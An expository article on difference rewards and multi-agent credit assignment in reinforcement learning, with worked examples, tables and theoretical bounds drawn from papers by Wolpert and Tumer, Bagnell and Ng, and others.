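# Difference rewards: paying each agent for its own contribution in multi-agent learning

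## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for what other agents did?

When two or more agents share a goal and learn from one score, part of each agent's reward comes from what the others did. Difference rewards, a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, are meant to address this. Each agent's reward is the difference between the team's result and the result the team would have had if that agent had acted otherwise.

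### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a network router or a video game character, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The policy often starts out random, and a learning algorithm then adjusts it to make actions followed by high reward more likely.

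Many algorithms do this by keeping an estimate, $Q$, of how much reward each action brings. In the simplest case, where every round stands alone, the agent takes action $a_i$, receives reward $r$ and updates the estimate:

$$Q(a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a_i) + \alpha\, r$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest reward moves the estimate. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, which is called exploration. The rule doesn't account for what caused $r$, so a high reward raises the estimate for $a_i$ even if $a_i$ had nothing to do with it.

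When there are several agents, they usually act at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. The choices of $n$ agents form the joint action, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which consists of agent $i$'s own action, $a_i$, and everyone else's, $a_{-i}$. The global reward $G(a)$ is a single number that scores the joint action. (Textbooks often use $G$ for the discounted sum of one agent's future rewards instead.) Designers tend to start from a global reward because it is the one they have. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in some applications a separate reward for each agent is hard to define, while a single reward for all of them is trivial. In football, for example, it is easier to count a team's goals than to measure the left back's contribution.

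### Which action, and which agent?

An agent that receives a reward has to work out what caused it. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) points out that the term has two meanings.

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which of an agent's past actions earned the reward. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, use the standard example of chess. A program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw only when the game ends, but the last move alone did not earn the result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty as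 telling lucky outcomes from the outcomes of informed decisions.

Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent earned the reward. It doesn't arise for a single agent, such as a lone chess program. When two agents each act once and receive their reward immediately, it is the only credit assignment problem they have, so solving the problem of delayed rewards wouldn't help them. In practice the two problems often occur together. When a team receives one reward at the end of a long episode, any action by any agent could have contributed to it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this case challenging and not well understood.

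### A two-agent example

Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example in which two agents gather resources on a grid, and each resource collected adds 1 to a reward that both receive. Agent A sees a resource and moves away from it just as agent B collects one. Because the reward is positive, the learning rule reinforces A's decision to move away.

Suppose agent 1's good action adds 1 point to $G$ and its bad action subtracts 1. Agent 2 works at a richer site, where a good action adds 4 points and a bad one subtracts 4. Both agents receive $G$ as their reward, a scheme called the team reward.

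| | Agent 2 acts well (+4) | Agent 2 acts badly (−4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts well (+1)** | G = 5 | G = −3 |
| **Agent 1 acts badly (−1)** | G = 3 | G = −5 |

In either column, agent 1's good action is worth 2 points more than its bad one. But agent 1 sees only the team reward each round, not the table. Suppose its estimates for both actions start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.5. In the first round, agent 1 acts badly and agent 2 acts well. The team reward is 3, so agent 1's estimate for the bad action rises to 1.5. In the second round, agent 1 acts well and agent 2 acts badly. The team reward is −3, so agent 1's estimate for the good action falls to −1.5. Agent 1 now ranks its actions in the wrong order. Agent 2, learning from the same rewards, ranks its actions correctly because its own choice determines most of the team reward.

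This error can persist over further rounds. Suppose agent 2 now settles on its good action. If agent 1 always takes the action with the higher estimate, it repeats the bad one and its estimate for that action climbs towards 3, so the team keeps receiving 3 when it could receive 5. Exploration can correct the error. Two more tries of the good action, each bringing a reward of 5, raise its estimate from −1.5 to 1.75 and then to 3.375, which is higher than the estimate for the bad action. If agent 2's choices instead keep varying independently of agent 1's, agent 2's points average out over many rounds. The team reward therefore need not mislead agent 1 permanently, but agent 1 needs extra trials to learn what one comparison with agent 2's action held fixed would have shown. The variation in agent 1's reward caused by agent 2's choices is attribution noise, and it grows with the size of the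 team.

Both problems in the example are general features of a shared reward. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes how an agent that behaves badly still receives a high reward, while an agent that behaves well receives less than it would have without the other's bad behaviour.

Exploration helps agent 1 in the example, but it also causes trouble because agent 2 explores too. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1998 result by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier on agents that each learn separately. Those agents could not distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment, and they failed on a problem with only two agents and three actions each.

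### Team reward and local reward

Work on difference rewards began in the late 1990s at NASA's Ames Research Center, where David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer ran a programme called "COllective INtelligence", or COIN. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) considered systems in which many agents learn with little or no central control, such as constellations of communication satellites, groups of planetary exploration vehicles and data networks. They called $G$ the "world utility" and each agent's own reward its "private utility", and asked how to derive the second from the first. They regarded this as an inverse problem, because a COIN designer starts from what the whole system should do and has to find the local rules, while economists and biologists mostly take the local rules as given and work out what the whole system will do. The designer also decides everything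 the artificial agents are rewarded for, whereas a regulator using anti-trust law can only add incentives to what people already want.

The most obvious choice is to give every agent the team reward, $G$. This removes any conflict of interest because, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note, no agent can improve its own return without improving everyone else's. For a handful of agents, that may be all a designer needs. Tumer and Wolpert argue in *A Survey of Collectives* that such systems work well with few agents but do not scale to hundreds or thousands. Somebody must also compute $G$ centrally and broadcast it to every agent, which is not always possible.

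The best-known problem with a team reward is free-riding, also called the "lazy agent" problem. An agent whose teammates do well receives a high reward whatever it does, so it has little incentive to improve its policy. Sunehag and colleagues describe another way an agent can become lazy, in a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

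How much a team reward hurts learning depends partly on what information the learning algorithm has. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), which compares team and individual rewards on the video game Space Invaders, explains that the team reward is noisy for an agent that treats the others as part of its environment, because it does not observe what they did. Algorithms that learn from the full joint action during training have an advantage because they can implicitly estimate each agent's contribution. The paper also suggests that a team reward may help even separate learners associate actions by different agents that led to high rewards, since every agent receives the same reward for the same joint action.

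The other obvious choice is a local reward, which depends only on one agent's actions or surroundings. It removes much or all of the noise. In the two-agent example, a local reward of +1 for agent 1's good action and −1 for its bad one would have taught agent 1 to rank the two correctly within the first two rounds. But that reward is safe only because the example's $G$ is a plain sum, in which neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Few real tasks have this property. In a foraging task that Maisonhaute and colleagues describe, a team does best when its two agents divide the resources between them and finish quickly. If each agent is rewarded only for what it collects itself, its best policy may be to go first for the resource nearest the other agent, which makes the whole job take longer. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' football example, a player who is promised a bonus for each goal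 may shoot when a pass would have given the team a better chance.

*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, an early paper by Wolpert, Tumer and Frank of the NASA group, measured the loss in simulations of two small networks, each under light, medium and heavy traffic. Every router sent its own traffic along whichever path promised that traffic the shortest delay. Delay at a router grows with load, so a router that takes the quickest path also slows down everyone else's packets on it. The routers performed 12.5% worse than the optimum, give or take 3 points, with average delay from about 9% to about 18% above the best value across the six combinations of network and traffic. They knew the recent load at every other router and had no noise to handle and nothing to learn, so the whole loss came from pursuing the wrong goal. The same mechanism applies to any system in which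 agents share a resource that slows down with use, but the percentage should not be applied to real traffic, because the networks were tiny and the paper was presenting a rival method.

Local rewards can still beat the team reward. Mao and colleagues trained routers to split traffic so that the busiest link in a network used as little of its capacity as possible. They compared several rewards on three network layouts, with ten training runs for each. The table shows the share of runs that converged, followed by the load on the busiest link, where lower is better.

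| Reward based on | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links (team reward) | 30%, 0.767 | 30%, 0.733 | 10%, 0.800 |
| The router's own links | 50%, 0.800 | 40%, 0.725 | 30%, 0.750 |
| Every link the router can send traffic over | 50%, 0.740 | 50%, 0.620 | 20%, 0.700 |
| All links plus the router's own links | 60%, 0.767 | 50%, 0.640 | 50%, 0.720 |

Both local rewards led to convergence more often than the team reward did on every layout. In this task, having a clearer signal mattered more than having a reward that exactly matched the team's goal. However, in most of the failed runs under the narrow local reward on the simple network, the fullest or emptiest link was one of two that no learning router was directly attached to, so congestion there never entered any agent's reward. Widening the reward to every link a router could send traffic over included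 those two links and lowered the load on the busiest link in all three networks. Adding the team reward to the narrow local one raised the convergence rate further. With ten runs per cell, a gap of ten percentage points is a single run, and Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The local rewards also still contained some noise, because other routers' traffic fills the same links.

Summing the two signals is a compromise, and someone has to choose the weights. The NASA programme instead pursued the idea that a reward gives an agent a clear learning signal only when it reflects that agent's own contribution to $G$. A router's contribution includes the delay it causes to other routers' packets, which a local reward ignores, but excludes whatever the others would have achieved anyway, which the team reward counts. The contribution is easy to calculate in the two-agent example,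 because agent 1's choice changes $G$ by 2 points whatever agent 2 does. It is harder to calculate on a shared link, where the harm done by one more packet depends on how many packets are already there.

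## How much do other agents' choices slow learning?

In the two-agent example, agent 1 needed extra trials because agent 2's points kept changing the team reward. The number of extra trials depends on how many other agents there are, how much their contributions vary, and how much the learning agent's own choice affects the team reward. This number is easiest to calculate when $G$ is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent.

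### Trials needed when contributions add up

Suppose a team has $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has two actions, and the better one adds $d$ more to $G$ than the other. Each other agent's contribution varies from round to round with variance $s^2$, independently of what anyone else does. Agent $i$ receives $G$ as its reward, tries each action $m$ times and compares the two average rewards.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the other agents give a single reward a variance of $(n-1)s^2$. Averaging over $m$ trials divides this by $m$, and the difference between two such averages has twice the variance of either one. The standard error of the comparison, which is the typical size of its error, is therefore

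$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(n-1)s^2}{m}}$$

A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real when it is at least two standard errors. Setting $d = 2\,\text{SE}$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of trials agent $i$ needs of each action:

$$m = \frac{8(n-1)s^2}{d^2}$$

When $s = d$, this comes to 8 trials of each action in a team of 2 and 800 in a team of 101. If the noise is roughly normal, an agent still ranks its two actions wrongly about 2% of the time after this many trials.

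The formula also explains why the two agents in the earlier example fared differently. Suppose each picks its actions at random. Agent 1's choice is worth 2 points and agent 2's contribution has a variance of 16, so agent 1 needs 32 trials of each action. Agent 2's choice is worth 8 points and agent 1's contribution has a variance of 1, so one trial of each action is plenty for agent 2. With a team reward, the agents that influence the reward least learn most slowly.

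All the agents can learn from the same rounds, so a team of 101 needs about 1,600 rounds in total. But if each agent has a 2% chance of error, two or three of the 101 will probably end up with the wrong ranking. A designer who wants every agent to get it right has to require a gap of more than two standard errors, and the number of trials needed then grows slightly faster than the team does. Dividing $G$ by $n$ to make it an average doesn't help, because it shrinks $d$ and $s$ by the same factor. Learning speed depends on the size of $d$ relative to the variation that the other agents cause, which is the idea behind Wolpert and Tumer's measure of learnability. An agent that received only its own contribution as its reward would need one trial of each action, whatever the size of the team.

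### Noise and bias

This calculation assumes that the others contribute the same amount on average whichever action agent $i$ takes, so their choices add noise that averages out. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a general version of this for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust an agent's policy directly instead of keeping an estimate for each action. They show that subtracting a quantity from the reward leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged if the quantity's expected value, given what the agent has already observed, does not depend on the agent's own action. The others' total contribution meets this condition when the reward is the sum of the agents' contributions and the agents choose independently. Subtracting it saves trials without changing what the agent eventually learns.

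If the others' average contribution does depend on agent $i$'s action, the comparison can be biased, and more trials won't correct it. Suppose agent 1 tries its good action by day and its bad action at night. Agent 2 acts badly in three quarters of the daytime rounds and well in three quarters of the night-time rounds, so it contributes −2 points on average by day and +2 at night. Agent 1's good action then appears to earn 1 − 2 = −1, and its bad action −1 + 2 = 1. The bad action looks 2 points better when it is really 2 points worse. To remove the bias, agent 1 would have to try both actions by day and both at night, and compare them separately for each period.

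Correlation between agents' choices is misleading when something else, such as the time of day, influences both agents. If agent 2 instead watches agent 1 and reacts to what it does, the reaction is a consequence of agent 1's choice, and agent 1 should take it into account.

When agents learn at the same time, the effect is similar, because each agent's teammates improve as it learns. Suppose agent 1 tries its good action for ten rounds while agent 2 is still acting badly, and the team reward is −3 each time. Agent 2 then learns to act well, and agent 1 tries its bad action for ten rounds and receives 3 each time. The bad action now looks 6 points better than the good one. Agent 1 could avoid this by switching between the two actions at random throughout, so that both benefited equally from agent 2's improvement. But a learning agent normally settles on one action and tries the other only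 occasionally, so its estimate for the neglected action dates from a time when its teammates behaved differently.

### A limit for any algorithm that sees only the global reward

In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that the speed of learning from the global reward alone depends on team size, even if each agent knows what the others did and can allow for it. Their result covers every algorithm that learns this way, including a central program that chooses and remembers all the agents' actions.

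The proof uses a simple problem with $n$ agents, each with two actions. For each agent, the right action earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0. Each trial has one round, nothing is random, and $G$ is the average of the local rewards. The algorithm has to find the right action for each agent, but it receives only $G$ after each trial.

The argument is based on counting the different policies the algorithm could output. After each trial, $G$ takes one of $n+1$ values, from $0/n$ to $n/n$, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ sequences of rewards. A deterministic algorithm always outputs the same policy after the same sequence, so it can output at most $(n+1)^m$ different policies.

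Now suppose that a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any fixed policy gets about half of them right. The chance that it gets nearly all of them right falls exponentially with $n$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of scoring at least $1-2\epsilon$ is no more than $\exp(-2(0.5-2\epsilon)^2 n)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the shortfall from the best possible score that the designer will tolerate. The chance that any of the algorithm's possible answers scores that well is therefore at most

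$$(n+1)^m \exp\!\left(-2(0.5-2\epsilon)^2 n\right)$$

If $m$ is small, this is below 1/4. There must then be at least one arrangement of right actions on which the algorithm fails. For $\epsilon$ below 0.05, solving for $m$ gives the number of trials that any such algorithm needs in the worst case:

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

Bagnell and Ng extend the result to randomized algorithms. The result can be understood in terms of information, since with 100,000 agents there are 100,000 yes-or-no facts to learn, and one value of $G$ can convey at most about 17 bits.

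Two simple strategies show how close an algorithm can get to this limit. A central program can run one trial, then change one agent's action at a time and see whether $G$ rises or falls, which takes $n+1$ trials. If each agent instead learns separately while the others choose at random, the earlier formula with $d = 1$ and $s^2 = 1/4$ gives about $4(n-1)$ rounds for both actions together.

| Agents | Minimum for any algorithm | Central program changing one action at a time | Separate learners (approximate) |
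|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 | 102 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 1,001 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 348 | 10,001 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,780 | 100,001 | 400,000 |

Knowing the others' actions helps, but the number of trials still grows almost in proportion to the size of the team. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, and suggest that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Their formula guarantees only that it takes at least about 2,800 days, or under eight years. The larger figure comes from reading "roughly linear in $n$" as $n$ itself, which leaves out the constant and the logarithm.

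With local rewards, a single trial would be enough in the one-step problem, because every agent would see its own 1 or 0. Bagnell and Ng prove that in a much wider class of problems, with many steps and with agents that influence their neighbours, the number of trials needs to grow only with $\log n$. Going from 100 agents to 100,000 multiplies $\log n$ by 2.5. Their algorithm lets the agents explore, uses the data to estimate how each agent's surroundings behave and what reward it receives, and then works out a good policy from the estimates. Each trial provides new data about every agent. A larger team needs more trials only because it has more estimates that could be wrong, and the growth is logarithmic because the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as data accumulates.

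The result depends on several assumptions:

- $G$ is the average of local rewards that the algorithm can observe, and each local reward depends only on one agent's own state and action.
- The algorithm knows which agents influence which, and no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours.
- While exploring, the agents encounter every combination of neighbouring states often enough to estimate what happens there.

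The third assumption is harder to meet in large neighbourhoods, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. Bagnell and Ng can relax it by letting agents act at random, but the number of trials then depends much more heavily on the size of the neighbourhoods and the length of the task. Working out the policy from the estimates can also take a lot of computation. Many tasks have no local rewards that add up to $G$.

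Bagnell and Ng also tested a noisy version of the one-step problem, in which the right action earned 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong action with probability 0.2. One algorithm received the local rewards, and the other estimated them from $G$ by least-squares fitting. The first needed far fewer examples. (The text describes 400 agents, but the plot's title gives 200.) In a second test, agents chose when to reboot computers arranged in a ring, where a failed machine made its neighbours more likely to fail. A policy-gradient algorithm using local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size tried, up to more than 100 agents. With the global reward, the number grew roughly in proportion to the network's size. The second test is more informative because the agents affected one another, although the local version wasn't guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

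### Estimating the rest of the team's contribution

If an agent can't observe local rewards, it may still be able to estimate its own from the way the global reward changes over time. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, tried this with agents that could not see what the others were doing. Each agent models the global reward at time $t$ as

$$g_t = r(i) + b_t$$

where $r(i)$ is the agent's own reward for being in state $i$ (here $i$ labels a state, not an agent) and $b_t$ is everything else. The agent assumes that $r(i)$ is fixed and that $b_t$ drifts, changing by a small random amount each step with an average of zero.

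The agent separates the two with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter estimates $b_t$ and the reward for each state, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. At every step it predicts the global reward by adding the current estimates of $r(i)$ and $b_t$. It then divides the prediction error between them, assigning more to the less certain estimate. If the agent has visited a state many times, the estimate of that state's reward is fairly certain, so most of the error goes to $b_t$. The agent then learns from its estimate of $r(i)$ instead of from $g_t$.

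Suppose an agent moves from a state worth 0 to a new one worth 20 while the other agents' total rises from 100 to 101. The global reward then rises from 100 to 121. If the filter's estimate of $b_t$ is 100, it first estimates the new state's reward as 21 and refines that estimate on later visits. The method works because the agent's own reward can change abruptly between steps while the rest of the global reward, by assumption, changes slowly.

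Chang and colleagues first tested a single agent on a 5×5 grid with artificial drift added to the reward. The true rewards ranged from 0 to 20, but the agent received signals from −10 to 250. An agent using the filter learned the best policy, while an ordinary learner did not. The filter's reward estimates were all about 4 points too low. The filter cannot detect such an error from the observed rewards, because lowering every $r(i)$ by 4 and raising $b_t$ by 4 leaves $g_t$ unchanged. The error was harmless here because it did not change the differences between states.

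They then put ten agents on the grid and gave each one the sum of all ten rewards. The agents did not interfere with each other, so this was an additive problem like those analysed above. About half of the ordinary learners found the best policy early. When the others caught up, the global reward rose and the early learners' performance dropped sharply. Chang and colleagues say these agents "unlearned" their good behaviour.

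The two-agent example shows how this can happen. Suppose agent 2 is acting badly, and agent 1 has correctly learned that its good action yields a reward of −3 and its bad action −5. Agent 2 then switches to its good action. If agent 1 happens to explore its bad action in the next round, it receives 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for the bad action rises from −5 to −1. This is above −3, so agent 2's improvement has led agent 1 to wrongly prefer the bad action.

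Most of the ten agents with filters reached the best policy and kept it. Three settled on slightly worse policies, which Chang and colleagues attribute mostly to the exploration rate. They show one typical run, which is better evidence that unlearning can happen than of how often it does.

The model fails when an agent's contribution depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents are lifting a box and $G$ is 1 only if both lift. Lifting is worth 1 when the partner lifts and 0 when it doesn't, so no fixed $r(i)$ describes it. At best, the filter estimates an average over the partner's recent behaviour, which goes out of date when the partner changes. Steady improvement by the other agents also violates the assumption that $b_t$ has no upward trend, although Chang and colleagues suggest adding a term for one. Sudden changes, such as several agents switching policy at once, are harder to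 handle because they can show up as a change in the filter's estimate of the agent's own reward.

The filter can still be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true. In a final experiment, eight agents moved around a 4×4 grid to relay data between two sources and a receiver. Whether an agent's position was useful depended on where the others were. Averaged over ten runs, the network performed better when agents used filters than when they were ordinary learners, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

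### Policy gradients in larger teams

Most recent work on this question concerns policy-gradient algorithms. In their simplest form, agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$ with adjustable parameters $\theta_i$. After taking action $a_i$ and receiving $G$, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\hat g_i = G\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and $G$ determines how far to move. These steps improve the policy on average, but each one also depends on what the other agents happened to do, because their choices affect $G$.

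Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared this with an agent whose reward is averaged over everything the others might have done. The difference in variance between the two is the part that comes from the other agents' choices. They proved that

$$\text{excess variance} \le (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected result relative to that agent's average action, and $B$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bound has the same $n-1$ as the additive calculation but doesn't require contributions to add up. The variance can be much smaller than this upper limit.

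Kuba and colleagues also showed that the factor $n-1$ disappears from the bound if each agent subtracts a baseline equal to the expected result over its own possible actions, given what the others did. The rest of the bound depends on the agent's own exploration. This result assumes the agent knows the expected results exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how the variance of gradient estimates grows with the number of agents. In their one-step game, each agent assigns one unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents share the cost of congestion. The game is simple enough that they could calculate the true gradient and compare the noisy estimates with it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times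 as many agents, which is slightly faster than proportional growth.

In the same paper, Yang and Liu tested two standard algorithms and their own on a simulated cloud-computing task. Their algorithm also uses a mathematical model of how an efficient system should behave. All three did about equally well with 2 agents. With 10, the standard algorithms scored about −29 and the new one −9.7, where closer to zero is better, even though the standard ones trained for 2.5 times as long. Noise probably explains part of the gap, but the new algorithm also had information that the others lacked.

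Yang and Liu argue that noise still grows with team size in methods that estimate each agent's contribution from a shared result. This seems to conflict with Kuba and colleagues' finding that a baseline can remove this growth. The assumption of exact knowledge may explain the difference, since it is harder to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently when there are more agents.

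Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, derived bounds on the total number of samples that policy-gradient learning needs. Their method uses local rewards but leaves out those that an agent's action could not yet have affected. If no agent affects any other, the bound for their method grows with $n^2$, compared with $n^3$ for the standard algorithm. If every agent affects every other immediately, both bounds grow with $n^4$. These are also upper bounds, so they don't prove that the standard algorithm is slower. They don't contradict Bagnell and Ng's $\log n$ either, because Le and Ta measure accuracy on the sum of the local rewards, while Bagnell and Ng use the average. Keeping the error in the sum fixed requires greater accuracy for each agent as the team grows.

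In Le and Ta's experiments on a coordination task, the global reward worked well for small teams and poorly for large ones, as expected from the theory. Their method outperformed both local and global rewards on a foraging benchmark, where it had to learn which agents affected which. It did not improve results on a third benchmark, which was based on video game combat.

Variance alone can understate the problem when the reward isn't a sum of the agents' separate contributions. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) considers agents that each choose between two actions and receive a reward of 1 only if they all choose the same one. Ten agents choosing at random match in only one round in 512. In every other round the reward is 0 and the basic algorithm learns nothing. The paper shows that the probability of a step in the right direction falls exponentially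 with the number of agents. This is consistent with Kuba and colleagues' linear limit because the problem comes from the expected gradient shrinking faster than the noise, not from exploding variance. The paper calls the example somewhat artificial, but any task that gives a reward only when every agent does its part has the same difficulty.

The noise can matter even in small teams. Ben-Gal and Tong studied groups of language models that each answer the same mathematics problem. A router picks one of the answers, and only that answer receives a grade. Before training, they measured the noise in the agents' learning signals for one role in the team. A signal that estimated the agent's own contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. In training, none of the signals they tried was clearly better with three agents,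 but with nine, agents learned faster from the contribution signal than from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

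## What must an agent's reward do to be useful?

A useful reward must be factored and have high learnability. It is factored if any change in the agent's action that raises $G$ also raises the reward, and any change that lowers $G$ also lowers it. It has high learnability if it responds more to the agent's own action than to everyone else's. An agent could learn very quickly from a reward that depended only on its own action, because the other agents would add no noise to it. But learnability alone is not enough, since the selfish routers described earlier had no noise to handle and still left the network slower than it needed to be.

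### An example with two routers

Suppose two routers, agents 1 and 2, each choose between link X and link Y. Agent 1's traffic is worth 3 points to the network on X and 2 on Y. Agent 2's traffic is worth 12 points on X and 2 on Y. If both choose the same link, congestion reduces the network's total by 2 points.

Agent 1 could receive any of three rewards. The team reward is $G$. The local reward is the value of agent 1's own traffic, 3 or 2, with nothing subtracted for congestion. The difference reward is $G$ minus what $G$ would be without agent 1. Without agent 1, $G$ would be 12 when agent 2 uses X and 2 when it uses Y.

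| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward (G) | Local reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | X | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| X | Y | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Agent 1 should use whichever link agent 2 does not, and both the team reward and the difference reward are higher when it does. When agent 2 uses X, agent 1's move from X to Y raises both rewards by 1 point. When agent 2 uses Y, the same move lowers both by 3 points. Agent 1's local reward is always higher on X, which is the wrong choice when agent 2 uses X.

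A factored reward only has to move in the same direction as $G$ when the agent changes its own action. If agent 1 stays on X and agent 2 moves from Y to X, $G$ rises from 5 to 13 but agent 1's difference reward falls from 3 to 1. This drop doesn't mislead agent 1 about which link to use, because agent 1 doesn't control agent 2's choice.

Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, worked out which rewards are factored. They are the ones that a designer can write as

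$$g_i(a) = \Phi(G(a),\, a_{-i})$$

where $\Phi$ increases strictly with $G$ for any fixed choice of the others' actions, $a_{-i}$. The designer may therefore stretch or shift $G$ differently for each combination of the others' actions, as long as the order of agent $i$'s own options stays the same. The difference reward shifts $G$ by an amount that depends only on the others.

### Intelligence and the central equation

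In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, put both requirements into one mathematical framework. It starts from a measure of how good an agent's action was, given what the others did. They call this the agent's "intelligence", although it describes a single choice and an agent can score well by luck. For any reward $U$, it is the share of the agent's possible actions that would have earned no more than the one it took:

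$$\epsilon_{i,U}(a) = \text{share of actions } a_i' \text{ for which } U(a_i', a_{-i}) \le U(a)$$

If a router has ten routes and four would have been better than the one it chose, its intelligence is 0.6. An agent that takes its best available action has an intelligence of 1. The measure depends only on how a reward ranks the options, so a designer can use it to compare rewards with different scales. When both routers in the example use X, agent 1's intelligence is 1 according to its local reward but 0.5 according to $G$.

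Let $s$ stand for everything the designer controls, mainly the agents' rewards. Let $\epsilon_g$ be the list of all the agents' intelligences according to their own rewards, and $\epsilon_G$ the same list according to $G$. The "central equation" gives the probability of each value of $G$ for a given design:

$$P(G \mid s) = \int P(G \mid \epsilon_G, s) \left[ \int P(\epsilon_G \mid \epsilon_g, s)\, P(\epsilon_g \mid s)\, d\epsilon_g \right] d\epsilon_G$$

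Each of the three probabilities on the right corresponds to something a designer wants, and Wolpert associates each with a different field.

| Term | What the designer wants | Field |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\epsilon_g \mid s)$ | Agents find actions that do well by their own rewards | Machine learning |
| $P(\epsilon_G \mid \epsilon_g, s)$ | Actions that do well by the agents' own rewards also do well by $G$ | Economics |
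| $P(G \mid \epsilon_G, s)$ | When every agent's action does well by $G$, the value of $G$ is close to the highest possible | Search |

The equation follows from the rules of probability and is true of any system, so it doesn't predict anything by itself. It is useful because it separates three ways a team can fail. The routers that each took the quickest path chose actions that scored well on their own rewards but badly on $G$. Agents in a large team with a team reward have the right goal but struggle to find good actions. The two agents lifting a box can fail in the third way, because $G$ is 1 only if both lift. If neither is lifting, neither can raise $G$ alone, so both have an intelligence of 1 while $G$ is 0.

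A system is factored when every agent's reward is factored. Each agent's intelligence is then the same whether measured by its own reward or by $G$, so an agent that does well by its own reward also does well by $G$. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action at which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. In a factored system, the Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the joint actions at which no agent can raise $G$ in this way.

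Wolpert and Tumer describe these equilibria as local maxima of $G$. In a later paper, Wolpert describes them more precisely as joint actions where no agent can raise $G$ by changing its action alone. $G$ may still rise if several agents change together, as it does when both agents start lifting the box. If $G$ has a highest value, at least one equilibrium exists, because no agent can improve on the best joint action. In the router example, the best joint action is the only equilibrium, with agent 1 on Y and agent 2 on X. When a task has several equilibria, the agents may not reach a good one.

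### Opacity

The team reward is always factored, yet agents in large teams learn slowly from it. Wolpert and Tumer measure this problem with a quantity they call opacity, which is high when learnability is low. To calculate it for a joint action $a$, take some alternative joint action $a'$. First switch the other agents to their actions in $a'$ while agent $i$ keeps its own, and note how much agent $i$'s reward changes. Then go back to $a$, switch only agent $i$, and note the change again. Opacity is the average ratio of these two changes:

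$$\Omega_{i,U}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a'}\!\left[\frac{|U(a) - U(a_i, a_{-i}')|}{|U(a) - U(a_i', a_{-i})|}\right]$$

The average weights the alternatives using probabilities that reflect how the agents behave. Wolpert and Tumer relate opacity to expected intelligence through the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_{i,U}] \le 1 - K, \qquad K \le \mathbb{E}[\Omega_{i,U}]$$

If the expected opacity is close to zero, $K$ cannot be much above zero, and the upper limit on expected intelligence is close to 1. Low opacity therefore allows an agent to do well but doesn't guarantee it, although Wolpert and Tumer report that the bound is usually tight in practice.

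The bound doesn't prove that an agent with high opacity must do badly either, since $K$ can be much smaller than the expected opacity. In the earlier two-agent example with separate contributions, the team reward has an opacity of 8/2 = 4 for agent 1, yet agent 1 usually ranked its actions correctly after 32 trials of each. Opacity is better understood as a guide to how much experience an agent needs than as a limit on what it can eventually learn.

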